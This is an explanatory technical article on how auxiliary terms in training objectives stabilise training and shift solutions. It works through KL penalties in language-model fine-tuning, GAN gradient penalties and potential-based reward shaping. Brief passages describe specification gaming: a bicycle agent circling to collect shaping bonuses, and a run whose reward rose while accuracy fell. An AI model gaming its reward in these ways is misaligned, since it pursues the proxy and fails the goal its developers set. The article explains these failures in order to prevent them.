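# Auxiliary stabilising terms in training objectives: when they help and when they distort the result

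## What is a stabilising term, and what counts as distortion?

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve a training objective, which is a formula that turns the network's outputs into a single score. The objective is called a loss if lower scores are better and a reward if higher scores are better. Developers often find that the formula they care about, the target objective, trains badly on its own. They then add a stabilising term, multiplied by a number called its coefficient. This makes training more stable, but the network may not end up where the target objective alone would have taken it.

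*Adaptive Norm-Based Regularization for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general form as J(θ) + λΩ(θ), where θ is the parameters, J is the original objective, Ω is the added penalty and λ is its coefficient. Setting λ to zero leaves the original objective, but any positive value changes what the network minimises. Whether that change matters depends on the penalty, the size of λ and the reason for adding the penalty.

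### Losses, games and policies

The usual way to minimise a loss is gradient descent. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The training algorithm moves every parameter a small step downhill, then computes the gradient again. For example, a model with one parameter x and the loss (x − 1)² has the gradient 2(x − 1). Starting from x = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the first step takes x to 0.2 and the second to 0.36, and the steps shrink as x approaches 1, where the gradient is zero. Real training sets are too large to compute the exact gradient at every step, so the algorithm estimates it from a small random batch, which adds some noise to each step.

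Many systems minimise a weighted sum of several losses. For example, *Querying Counterfactuals on Tissue Graphs with Supervised Disentanglement* (2026) trains a model of tissue on a reconstruction loss plus a classification term and a spatial term, minus an adversarial term, each with its own coefficient.

Other objectives have two players. In a generative adversarial network, one network (the generator) produces images and another (the discriminator) is trained to distinguish them from real ones. One network minimises the quantity that the other maximises. The solution of such a min-max game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third.

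In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are pieces of text. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is defined as H = −Σ π(a) log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. With two actions and natural logarithms, an even split has an entropy of 0.693, a 90/10 split has 0.325, and a 100/0 split has 0.

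The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) )

KL divergence weights each log-ratio by the distribution written first, so swapping the two distributions changes the result. Suppose a reference policy gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and a trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Reverse KL, with the trained policy written first, is 0.368. Forward KL, with the reference first, is 0.511. If the trained policy never gives the second answer, reverse KL rises only to 0.693, but forward KL becomes infinite because the reference still gives that answer some probability. Reverse KL is infinite in the opposite case, where the trained policy gives an answer that the reference rules out. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) gives the formula for the usual penalty in language-model training, which is reverse KL, the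 average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over the trained model's own outputs.

### How training fails

The one-parameter example can show both oscillation and divergence. With a step size of 1 instead of 0.1, x jumps back and forth between 0 and 2 indefinitely. With a step size of 1.1, each overshoot is 20% larger than the last. A smaller step fixes both problems. Two networks in a min-max game can circle their equilibrium for a different reason, because each network's updates change the other's objective. A smaller step may not be enough to stop this.

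*A Semiparametric Framework for Stochastic Fundamental Diagram Modeling* (2026), a paper on traffic flow, tests a term added to aid convergence by training two models with and without it on five splits of the data. Without the term, both models had highly volatile loss curves and converged more slowly, and one failed to converge on two of the five splits. This is good evidence that the term was needed, but it doesn't show whether the term distorted the result, because a run that never converges leaves no target solution to compare with.

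Collapse is a narrowing of outputs, as when a generator draws the same few faces or a policy puts nearly all its probability on a few actions before trying the rest. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes how this happens in REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that raises the probability of actions that led to high returns. Early choices keep reinforcing themselves even when better actions exist. *Yahtzee* (2026) reports the problem in agents that learned the dice game, mostly in decisions about which dice to reroll, and counters it with an entropy bonus that has separate coefficients for rolling and scoring. The game has many stable but inferior policies, such as going for a Yahtzee every time. Collapse also occurs in larger systems. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, an account of one practitioner's training runs, mentions a language-model search agent whose entropy collapsed at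 step 30.

However, a narrow policy is not always a training failure. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out that if reward is the only objective, the best possible language model has minimal entropy and produces the small set of texts that score highest. Unlike in Yahtzee, where collapse kept the agent from reaching the target solution, collapse here is the target solution, so a term that prevents it deliberately changes the target.

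One objective can also swamp another because its loss is much larger. If a reconstruction loss is around 200 and a classification loss around 0.5, equal coefficients may leave the classifier with almost no influence on training. To correct for this, the tissue model multiplies each auxiliary loss by the ratio of the reconstruction loss's average size to that auxiliary loss's average size, both taken from the first pass through the data. In this example the ratio would be 400. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) sets its weight in much the same way from a single batch, and found the added loss similarly effective when the rescaled coefficient was anywhere from 1 to 16. Matching sizes is still a rough method, because adding a constant of 1,000 to a loss drastically changes the ratio without changing any gradient.

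### Distortion in one variable

Distortion is the difference between the solution of the target objective with the added term and its solution without it. For example, the target (x − 1)² has its minimum at x = 1. Adding the penalty c·x² on large values of x changes the gradient to 2(x − 1) + 2cx, which is zero at x = 1/(1 + c). With c = 0.1, the minimum moves from 1 to about 0.909.

| Coefficient c | New minimum | Distortion (distance from 1) | Target loss at the new minimum |
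|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.0083 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.98 |

For small c the shift is nearly proportional to c, which follows from a general formula. The target loss rises much more slowly than the shift because it is flat near its minimum. This is reassuring if only the loss matters, but it also makes the loss a poor way to detect whether the solution has moved. In the last row the added term dominates the target, and the minimum is almost the same as that of the penalty alone.

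If the added term were c(x − 1)² instead, the minimum would stay at 1 for every c, so the term would be neutral. But writing this term requires already knowing the solution. A useful neutral term is one we can write without knowing the target solution, but whose gradient is still zero there.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) analyses the quadratic penalty for losses with many parameters. Some of these losses have flat directions, along which the solution can move a long way when one training example changes. Adding (α/2)‖w‖², where w is the list of parameters, gives the loss curvature in every direction. For a loss with curvature α, replacing one training example changes the loss at any test point by at most 4L²/(αN), where N is the number of examples and L limits how steeply the loss can change. Doubling α halves this bound, but too large an α pulls the solution towards zero.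 Stability here means insensitivity to the data, not convergence of the training run, but the drawback is the same as in the table.

### Slow training and noisy gradients

A run can stop well short of x = 1 without distortion if it takes too few steps. From x = 0 at a step size of 0.1, ten steps on the plain target reach 0.893, which is further from 1 than the penalised minimum. Thirty steps reach 0.999. With the penalty at c = 0.1, a run is at 0.909 after thirty steps and stays there with further steps. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make a related distinction in *Position*, where they compare penalties with enforced constraints. A penalty coefficient determines which problem a run solves, whereas the step size used to adjust an enforced constraint affects how well the run solves its problem.

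The similarity between 0.893 and 0.909 is not a coincidence. According to Zhao, small steps and early stopping act as implicit regularisers, limiting how far training can go even though the objective is unchanged. A result that looks like the effect of a penalty may therefore come from unfinished training.

Gradient noise is also distinct from distortion. Suppose each gradient estimate has a random error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1. At a step size of 0.1, x scatters around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.17, nearly twice the distortion at c = 0.1. The scatter is still centred on 1, and reducing the step size to 0.01 shrinks its standard deviation to about 0.05. With the penalty, a smaller step size also shrinks the scatter, but the centre stays at 0.909.

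A constant error in the estimate causes more trouble. If every estimate is 0.2 too high, the run settles at 0.9, which looks just like distortion even though nobody has added a term. Actor-critic methods run this risk because they train a policy using a critic's predictions of future reward in place of noisy observed returns. Bista describes this as trading variance for bias, because the updates become steadier but an inaccurate critic can push the policy in the wrong direction.

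Developers can sometimes reduce noise without changing the solution. *PEIRA* (2026) presents a method for learning representations from paired views of the same data. Direct estimates of the original objective's gradient can be noisy enough to destabilise training, so the paper derives an auxiliary objective with exactly the same gradient, in which a running average can replace the noisy quantity. The auxiliary objective is another way to compute the original gradient, so it causes no distortion as long as the averaged quantities are accurate.

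### Why the reason for a term matters

Developers add terms to make training converge, to express a second goal, or to guard against errors in the objective itself. The definition of distortion is the same in all three cases, but the target objective differs, so the same shift can be an unwanted side effect in one case and the intended result in another.

When a developer adds a term only to make training converge, as with the traffic model, the original formula is still the target, and any shift away from its solution is a drawback. The developer would drop the term if training could converge without it.

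When an added term represents a second goal, it changes what the right answer is. Suppose x is the amount of memory a program uses, (x − 1)² measures how badly it performs, and the developer also wants to save memory. Then (x − 1)² + 0.1x² may be the intended objective, and its minimum, x = 0.909, is the right answer. Distortion now comes from a wrong coefficient. Using 0.2 instead of 0.1 moves the minimum to 0.833, an error of 0.076. An entropy term can be either a training aid or part of the goal. Bista notes that in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, entropy is often a helper that encourages exploration, whereas in soft actor-critic, another such algorithm, it belongs to the main objective and changes which policy is best.

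When the written objective is faulty, moving away from its solution can improve the result. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In the one-variable case, suppose the developer wants x = 0.9, but the loss (x − 1)² is slightly wrong and puts the minimum at 1. The penalty at c = 0.1 then cuts the error from 0.1 to 0.009, while at c = 1 it raises the error to 0.4. Developers can't calculate this during training because they don't have the correct objective. They need an outside check, such as human judges or a separate test, to tell a helpful shift from a harmful one.

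One term can serve several of these purposes at once. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts which text people will prefer. From the reward they subtracted β log(π/ρ), where π is the trained policy's probability for the text, ρ is the original model's and β is the coefficient. The average of this penalty is β times the reverse KL. They write that the term acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks it was also part of the task definition, because people judged only style and the KL term had to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) also gives the first two purposes.

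The entropy bonus follows from KL(π‖ρ) = −H(π) − Σ π(a) log ρ(a). Subtracting the divergence from the reward adds the policy's entropy and a bonus for text to which the original model gives high probability. A single β therefore sets the strength of all these effects. A developer who lowers β to get closer to the maximum of the reward also weakens the protection against a faulty reward model and, in the style tasks, loses some coherence.

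The maximum of the reward may not be the right point of comparison. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues that the penalised problem is the proper one to solve. In this view, the original model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and the solution is the updated belief. If so, the KL term is part of the target objective and causes no distortion, provided that β gives the evidence its proper weight. This view is easier to accept when the reward is a network's estimate of human preferences than when it comes from a program that checks whether a sum is correct.

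## Why does adversarial training oscillate, and which added terms stop it?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a target solution that is easy to describe and hard to reach. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in 2014. The generator makes each image from a list of random numbers, and the discriminator gives every image, real or generated, a score D. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, write the objective the two networks share as

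L = average of f(D(generated image)) + average of f(−D(real image))

where the usual choice of f is f(u) = −log(1 + e^(−u)). This f rises with u, so the discriminator, which maximises L, learns to give generated images positive scores and real images negative ones. The generator minimises L by shifting its images towards lower scores. If both networks can represent any function, the game has a single Nash equilibrium. The generator reproduces the distribution of the real data, and the discriminator scores all of it 0 because there is no difference left to detect.

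Gradient descent often fails to reach this equilibrium. The two networks may circle it or diverge, or the generator may undergo mode collapse. In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed several added terms to prevent these failures. A GAN with just two parameters is enough to show why some of them work and others don't.

### The Dirac-GAN

In the Dirac-GAN of Mescheder and colleagues, every real data point is 0 and the generator outputs a single number θ. Both are Dirac distributions, meaning that all the probability is on one point. The discriminator is a line through the origin, D(x) = ψx, with slope ψ. The objective becomes f(ψθ) + f(0), and its only equilibrium is θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator is flat.

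With very small steps, training changes the two parameters at these rates, where f′ is the derivative of f:

dθ/dt = −f′(ψθ)·ψ

dψ/dt = f′(ψθ)·θ

Time t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Suppose training starts at θ = 1 with a flat discriminator. The slope ψ rises, because the generated point lies to the right of the real ones, and the rising slope pushes θ down towards 0. But ψ is at its largest when θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots to the negative side. The slope then falls, and once it is negative it pushes θ back up. Nothing flattens the discriminator when θ is 0, because the real and generated points then coincide and every slope gives the same value of L.

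The squared distance from the equilibrium is θ² + ψ². Its rate of change is 2θ·(−f′ψ) + 2ψ·(f′θ) = 0, so the parameters move around a circle forever. Near the equilibrium, f′ is about 1/2, so one lap takes about 12.6 units of time.

The eigenvalues of the Jacobian lead to the same conclusion, and this method also works for larger networks. The Jacobian is the matrix that shows how a small shift in each parameter changes every parameter's rate of change. At the equilibrium of the Dirac-GAN, its rows are (0, −f′(0)) and (f′(0), 0). Motion near the equilibrium behaves like e^(λt), where λ is an eigenvalue. The real part of λ sets how fast the distance from the equilibrium grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part sets how fast the parameters rotate around it. Here the eigenvalues are ±i·f′(0). Their real part is zero, so the parameters rotate without getting closer.

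Actual training takes finite steps, and a straight step tangent to a circle lands slightly outside it. In simultaneous gradient descent, where both networks update at once, each step near the equilibrium multiplies the squared distance by 1 + h²f′(0)², where h is the step size. Starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0 with h = 0.1, the first step leaves θ at 1 and moves ψ to 0.05, which raises the squared distance from 1 to 1.0025. Near the equilibrium, 1,000 steps of this size multiply the distance by about 3.5. A smaller step slows this outward spiral but can't reverse it. With h = 0.01, covering the same training time takes 10,000 steps, which still multiply the distance by 1.13.

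Other changes to the training procedure don't help much either. If the networks take turns to update, the eigenvalues still prevent a steady approach to the equilibrium, and Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles around it. They found that giving the two networks different learning rates didn't produce convergence. A variant of the generator's loss from the original 2014 work converges in continuous time, but the distance to the equilibrium shrinks only as 1/√t, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as long.

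Image GANs may have the same problem as this small example. Earlier work proved that GANs converge near the equilibrium when the real and generated distributions both have a density over the whole data space. Images probably don't meet this condition, because realistic images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A discriminator can slope steeply in directions that leave the surface without changing its score on any real image, just as ψ can take any value when θ is 0. Even if the data spread slightly off the surface, the eigenvalues stay close to the imaginary axis and training may need extremely small steps.

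### A penalty on the discriminator's slope

The Dirac-GAN lacks any force that flattens the discriminator, and a gradient penalty supplies one. Subtracting (g/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective, where g is the coefficient, changes its rate to

dψ/dt = f′(ψθ)·θ − gψ

This is a zero-centred penalty, meaning that it is smallest at a slope of zero. The second row of the Jacobian becomes (f′(0), −g). The eigenvalues then solve λ(λ + g) + f′(0)² = 0, which gives

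λ = −g/2 ± √(g²/4 − f′(0)²)

For any positive g, both eigenvalues have a negative real part, so the parameters approach the equilibrium if the step size is small enough. The usual f has f′(0) = 1/2, which gives these values:

| Penalty strength g | Eigenvalues | Slowest real part | Eventual loss of distance per unit of time | Step size must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | 0 | none | no step size works |
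| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.497i | −0.05 | 5% | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | −0.5 | 39% | 4 |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.975 | −0.025 | 2.5% | 0.2 |

At g = 0.1 the parameters still circle the equilibrium, but their distance from it falls by almost half on each lap. With a step size of 0.1, 1,000 steps now reduce the distance to about 2% of its starting value instead of multiplying it by 3.5. The rotation disappears at the critical strength, g = 2|f′(0)| = 1, where convergence is fastest.

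A stronger penalty makes training worse again. At g = 10 the slope quickly settles at about ψ = 0.05θ, where the two terms in its rate of change cancel. The discriminator is then so flat that the generator, which moves at half the slope, covers only 0.025θ per unit of time. The strong penalty also limits the step size, because ψ overshoots and diverges at steps above 0.2.

The equilibrium stays at θ = 0 and ψ = 0 in every row because the penalty's gradient, gψ, is zero there. The penalty is therefore a neutral term. It has the same quadratic form as the penalty c·x² that moved the minimum in the one-variable example, but it pulls ψ towards its value at the target solution. Developers can write it without knowing what the data look like, as long as they know that the discriminator is flat once the generator has matched the data.

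This argument assumes that the generator can match the data exactly. If the generator is too small to do so, its output still differs from the data, and the best discriminator has nonzero slopes. The penalty reduces those slopes, which can change where training ends up. Mescheder and colleagues prove their results only for a generator that can match the data, and leave the other case to future work.

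### Why a target slope of one fails

WGAN-GP, which Gulrajani and colleagues introduced in 2017, also penalises the discriminator's gradient, but for any deviation from a slope of 1. It builds on the Wasserstein GAN, which replaces f(u) with u and limits how steep the discriminator can be. Without this limit, the discriminator could increase its objective indefinitely by scaling up its scores. The penalty was a practical way to impose the limit.

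In the Dirac-GAN, the WGAN-GP penalty is (g/2)(|ψ| − 1)², where ψ is the discriminator's slope. Suppose the generator has reached θ = 0 and the slope is 0.01. The penalty pushes the slope up with a force of 0.99g, away from its equilibrium value of 0. If the slope reaches 1, the penalty is zero, but the slope then moves the generator away from 0. There is therefore no point where both parameters stay still. With g = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the slope jumps by about 0.1 at each step near the equilibrium, however close the parameters are. Mescheder and colleagues use this jump to prove that WGAN-GP can't converge to the equilibrium of the Dirac-GAN.

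The proof assumes a fixed step size and a fixed number of discriminator updates for each generator update. Training the discriminator to its optimum before every generator step might avoid the problem, but would take a lot of computation. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP has produced good images in practice, but don't explain why. A generator can therefore still be useful if training doesn't settle at the exact equilibrium, especially if the remaining movement around it is small.

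### Noise as a gradient penalty

Before gradient penalties became common, developers often stabilised GANs by adding random noise to the real and generated images given to the discriminator. In the Dirac-GAN, this noise makes the real and generated points overlap. Any slope then makes the discriminator score some noisy points wrongly, and these errors raise its loss more than the correct scores lower it, so training pushes the slope towards zero.

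With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the eigenvalues are f″(0)σ² ± √(f″(0)²σ⁴ − f′(0)²), where f″ is the second derivative of f. For the usual f, f″(0) = −1/4, so noise of variance σ² gives the same eigenvalues as a gradient penalty of strength g = σ²/2. The critical variance is 2, which corresponds to g = 1.

In *Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization*, Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) had already derived a gradient penalty from noise for GANs in general. When the noise is small, the discriminator's average score over noisy copies of an image is approximately its score for the clean image plus half the noise variance times the Laplacian, the sum of the score's second derivatives. Laplacians take a lot of computation in a deep network, but for the optimal discriminator they cancel between the real and generated data, leaving a term that contains only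 the squared gradient. Penalising the gradient therefore approximates the average effect of the noise without the randomness of sampling it. The approximation is reliable only when the noise is small and the discriminator is close to optimal.

Their penalty covers both real and generated images and gives more weight to those the discriminator misjudges. It belongs only in the discriminator's objective. If it were also in the generator's, the generator could lower its loss by placing images where the discriminator is steep, which would destabilise training close to convergence.

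Roth and colleagues tested the penalty on a ring of seven Gaussian clusters lying on a flat surface in three-dimensional space, which reproduces the thin-surface problem. Every run without the penalty collapsed after around 50,000 iterations, while training with it continued well past 200,000 iterations without collapse at several penalty strengths. Training took about 1.4 times as long with the penalty, because the algorithm has to differentiate through the discriminator's gradient as well as its score.

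### Which methods converge

Mescheder and colleagues extended the analysis from two parameters to general GANs. They simplified the penalty of Roth and colleagues into two versions without the weights:

R1 = (g/2) × average of ‖∇D‖² over real images

R2 = (g/2) × average of ‖∇D‖² over generated images

Here ∇D is the gradient of the score with respect to the image's pixels. In the Dirac-GAN both reduce to (g/2)ψ², because a straight line has the same slope everywhere. The table gives their findings on whether each method converges when training starts close to the equilibrium. "No" means that a method doesn't always converge.

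| Method | Converges if both distributions have a density | Converges in general, including on thin surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN, no added term | Yes | No |
| Wasserstein GAN | No | No |
| WGAN-GP | No | No |
| DRAGAN | Yes | No |
| Noise on real and generated data | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus optimisation | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted gradient penalty (Roth and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| R1, real data only | Yes | Yes |
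| R2, generated data only | Yes | Yes |

Like WGAN-GP, DRAGAN is a gradient penalty with a non-zero target slope, and it fails on the Dirac-GAN for a similar reason. Consensus optimisation penalises the norm of the gradients used in training. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (Munk, Harvey and Wood, 2020) later applied this idea to the generator alone.

The theorem for R1 and R2 makes three main assumptions: the generator can reproduce the data exactly, the discriminator at the solution is zero on and near the data, and the discriminator is expressive enough to detect any small departure of the generator from the data. Under these assumptions, if the steps are small enough and training starts close enough to the solution, the distance to the set of solutions shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

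Mescheder and colleagues compared five training methods on two-dimensional data, using four datasets and six network designs. With each method at its best settings, R1 and R2 did only slightly better than WGAN-GP or no added term. The gap was wider for images. On all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and on 1024×1024 portraits, training without a penalty soon led to mode collapse, while training with R1 stayed stable. R1 then became the standard penalty in StyleGAN, an influential family of image generators.

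### Far from the equilibrium

A local theorem covers only the last part of a training run. It doesn't specify how close the parameters must be to the equilibrium, and a generator with random initial parameters is unlikely to be close enough. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and plain gradient descent, whereas real training has noisy gradients and usually uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step.

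Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, found a case where this gap matters. They trained small networks on StackedMNIST, which combines three handwritten digits in each image to give 1,000 equally common combinations, or modes. They used a separate digit classifier to count how many modes the generator produced. They tested two losses: the original GAN loss and a relativistic loss that compares images in pairs.

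| Loss | Penalty | Modes covered | KL(generated‖real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | R1 | training diverged | – |
| Relativistic | R1 | training diverged | – |
| Original | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |

R1 alone satisfies the local theorem, yet it failed with both losses. Huang and colleagues varied the penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 for the relativistic loss, and no value stabilised training. Each time a run diverged, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded. R1 flattens the discriminator only at real images. Early in training, generated images are far from real ones, so a powerful discriminator can still be very steep around the generated images. The Dirac-GAN can't reproduce this failure because its discriminator has only one slope. Adding R2 flattens the discriminator around generated images too, and this stabilised training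 with both losses.

R1 can still work on its own. The same paper describes a simplified StyleGAN2 that trained stably on photographs of faces with R1 and a low learning rate. The StackedMNIST result shows that R1 isn't always enough, but it comes from one small network design on one dataset.

The R1 and R2 penalties made training with the original loss converge, but the generator still missed 307 of the 1,000 modes. A generator can do well against this loss by moving all its images just past a single boundary between "real" and "generated", even if they then resemble only some of the real data. The relativistic loss, proposed in *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018), addresses this by having the discriminator estimate the probability that a given real image is more realistic than a randomly chosen generated one. In the notation used here, the objective becomes the average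 of f(D(generated) − D(real)) over such pairs. Because each generated image is compared with a particular real one, there is a boundary near every real image, and the generator no longer benefits from skipping part of the data.

The relativistic loss replaces the target objective, so it isn't a stabilising term, and it doesn't stop oscillation. In the Dirac-GAN, D(real) is always 0, so the relativistic objective is f(ψθ), which differs from the original only by a constant and produces the same circles. Huang and colleagues therefore needed the penalties for stability and the relativistic loss for coverage. They also proved that the relativistic loss with either penalty converges near its equilibrium, under much the same assumptions as before.

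### Image quality

Huang and colleagues combined this loss with a modern network design in R3GAN. Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a pre-trained classifier extracts from generated and real images; lower is better. The table compares R3GAN with the best diffusion model in the paper for each dataset. Diffusion models build an image by repeatedly removing noise, so they run the network many times per image, while a GAN runs it once.

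| Dataset and resolution | R3GAN | Best diffusion model compared | Network runs per image for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces, 256×256 | 2.75 | 4.98 | 200 |
| FFHQ faces, 64×64 | 1.95 | 2.39 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.48 | 35 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 | 1.27 | 2.87 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 2.09 | 2.23 | 79 |

StyleGAN2 scored 3.78 on the larger faces. StyleGAN-XL, a later GAN, had better FID scores than R3GAN on four of the five datasets, including 1.52 on ImageNet at 64×64. Those scores may overstate its quality, because its discriminator and FID both use classifiers trained on ImageNet. R3GAN did better on recall, which measures how much of the variety in the real data the generator covers. Its recall peaked at 0.57 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.47 for StyleGAN-XL, and reached 0.59 on ImageNet at 64×64, slightly below the figure of about 0.63 for many diffusion models.

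Most of the improvement in these scores came from the network design, so they are weaker evidence for the penalties than they seem. In a series of shorter runs on faces, the simplified StyleGAN2 had an FID of 12.46. Switching to the relativistic loss with both penalties lowered it to 11.65, and then redesigning the networks lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the redesign possible. That is plausible, but they don't report results for the new networks trained with the old loss, which would test it. They also didn't try ImageNet above 64×64 or large-scale text-to-image generation.

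The R3GAN settings also show that a neutral term still needs a carefully chosen coefficient. The penalty strength started at 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 150 for the larger face images, a 3,000-fold difference, and fell tenfold early in training in every experiment. Huang and colleagues start high because the real and generated images are far apart at first, and a strong penalty smooths both distributions and makes learning easier. How often the penalty is applied also matters. StyleGAN2 applies its penalty on only some batches to save computation. When Huang and colleagues applied theirs on one batch in eight, FID became slightly worse on faces and CIFAR-10, and training on StackedMNIST failed to converge.

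## When does an added term move the solution, and by how much?

The penalty c·x² moved the minimum of the one-variable loss because its slope there was not zero. The R1 gradient penalty has zero slope at the equilibrium of the Dirac-GAN, so it left the equilibrium in place. For a smooth loss, we can estimate how far an added term moves the solution from the term's slope and the original loss's curvature, both taken at the original solution.

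### The first-order shift

Let f be the target loss, x* its minimum, Ω the added term and c its coefficient. Here x can be one parameter or a long list of them. At the new minimum, x_c, the two gradients cancel:

∇f(x_c) + c∇Ω(x_c) = 0

If c is small, x_c is close to x*. The gradient of f is zero at x* and grows roughly in proportion to the distance from it, so ∇f(x_c) is about H(x_c − x*). H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f at x*, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Replacing ∇Ω(x_c) with its value at x* and solving for the shift gives

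x_c − x* ≈ −c H⁻¹ ∇Ω(x*)

In the one-variable example, (x − 1)² has a second derivative of 2, and the penalty x² has a slope of 2 at x = 1. The predicted shift is therefore −c. The true shift is −0.091 at c = 0.1 and −0.5 at c = 1, so the formula is accurate only for small coefficients. Under the same approximation, the target loss rises by (c²/2)∇ΩᵀH⁻¹∇Ω, which is c² here.

Because the formula divides by the curvature, the solution moves furthest in the directions where the target is flattest. For example, adding the penalty c(x² + y²) to the loss (x − 1)² + 0.01(y − 1)² with c = 0.001 moves x from 1 to 0.999 and y from 1 to 0.909, about 90 times as far. Even so, the target loss rises by less than 0.0001.

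If the loss is completely flat in some direction, H has no inverse and the formula no longer applies. For example, the loss (x + y − 2)² is zero all along the line x + y = 2, so every point on the line is an equally good solution. Adding a tiny penalty on x² + y² puts the minimum close to (1, 1), the point on the line nearest the origin, and barely raises the original loss. Neural networks often have such flat directions, so the distance between two sets of parameters is a poor guide to whether one network is worse than the other.

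If the gradient of Ω is zero at x*, the predicted shift is zero, and x* stays a stationary point (the total gradient there is zero) at every coefficient. The added term can still change the solution, because it changes the curvature at x*, so x* could stop being a minimum, and it can create new minima elsewhere.

### Reward shaping

In reinforcement learning, a developer can add a term that avoids both problems. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, so developers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Careless shaping can lead an agent to pursue the added rewards instead of the goal. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received bonuses for moving towards its destination, and it learned to ride in circles to collect them repeatedly.

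Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The developer chooses a potential Φ, which gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. Each move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

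Suppose a corridor has three squares: start, middle and goal. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the task, γ is 0.9, and the potential is minus the number of steps left, which gives −2, −1 and 0 for the three squares. Moving from start to middle earns an extra 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, moving back subtracts 0.8, and the last step earns an extra 1. The table compares total discounted rewards under this scheme with those under a simple bonus of 1 for every step forward.

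| Route | Target reward only | With a bonus of 1 per step forward | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.90 | 2.80 | 2.90 |
| One step back on the way | 0.73 | 3.27 | 2.73 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | 5.26 | 2.00 |

The simple bonus reverses the order of the routes and makes endless pacing the best choice. Potential-based shaping adds exactly 2 to every route, so the order stays the same. The reason is a telescoping sum. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

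γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once on arrival and once on departure, with opposite signs. The first term vanishes at the goal, where the potential is zero, and also on an endless route, where γᵀ shrinks to zero. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof for individual actions. Shaping lowers the best achievable value of every action in state s by the same amount, the potential Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. The coefficient doesn't change it either, because multiplying the shaping term F by 10 is the same as using a potential ten times as large.

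Shaping adds the same amount to the expected return of every policy from a given start, so it doesn't change which policy is best among those a network can represent, even if the network is too small to represent the best policy overall. A GAN's gradient penalty is neutral only if the generator can match the data.

However, the argument requires the potential to be bounded if the task never ends, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If the task does end, the leftover term at the end must not depend on the agent's actions, which is usually ensured by setting the potential of every final state to zero. Suppose instead that one ending gives a reward of 1 and has potential 0, while another gives 0.8 and has potential 1. With γ = 0.9, shaping adds 0.9 to the second ending, which raises its total to 1.7 and makes it look better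 than the first.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims that a bonus for good reasoning doesn't change a language model's optimal policy. In its derivation, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the bonus for the finished response. That bonus differs between responses, so the cancellation alone doesn't prove the claim. If the bonus only broke ties between correct answers, the new optimum would still be optimal for the target objective, but that would need a separate argument.

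The potential can also change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential as the agent learns. The guarantee still holds if each move uses the current potential for the state it leaves and the next version for the state it enters. Bahrpeyma points out that the cancellation fails if an algorithm stores old moves and later updates only one of the two potentials. In games with several agents, the same construction preserves the Nash equilibria under similar conditions.

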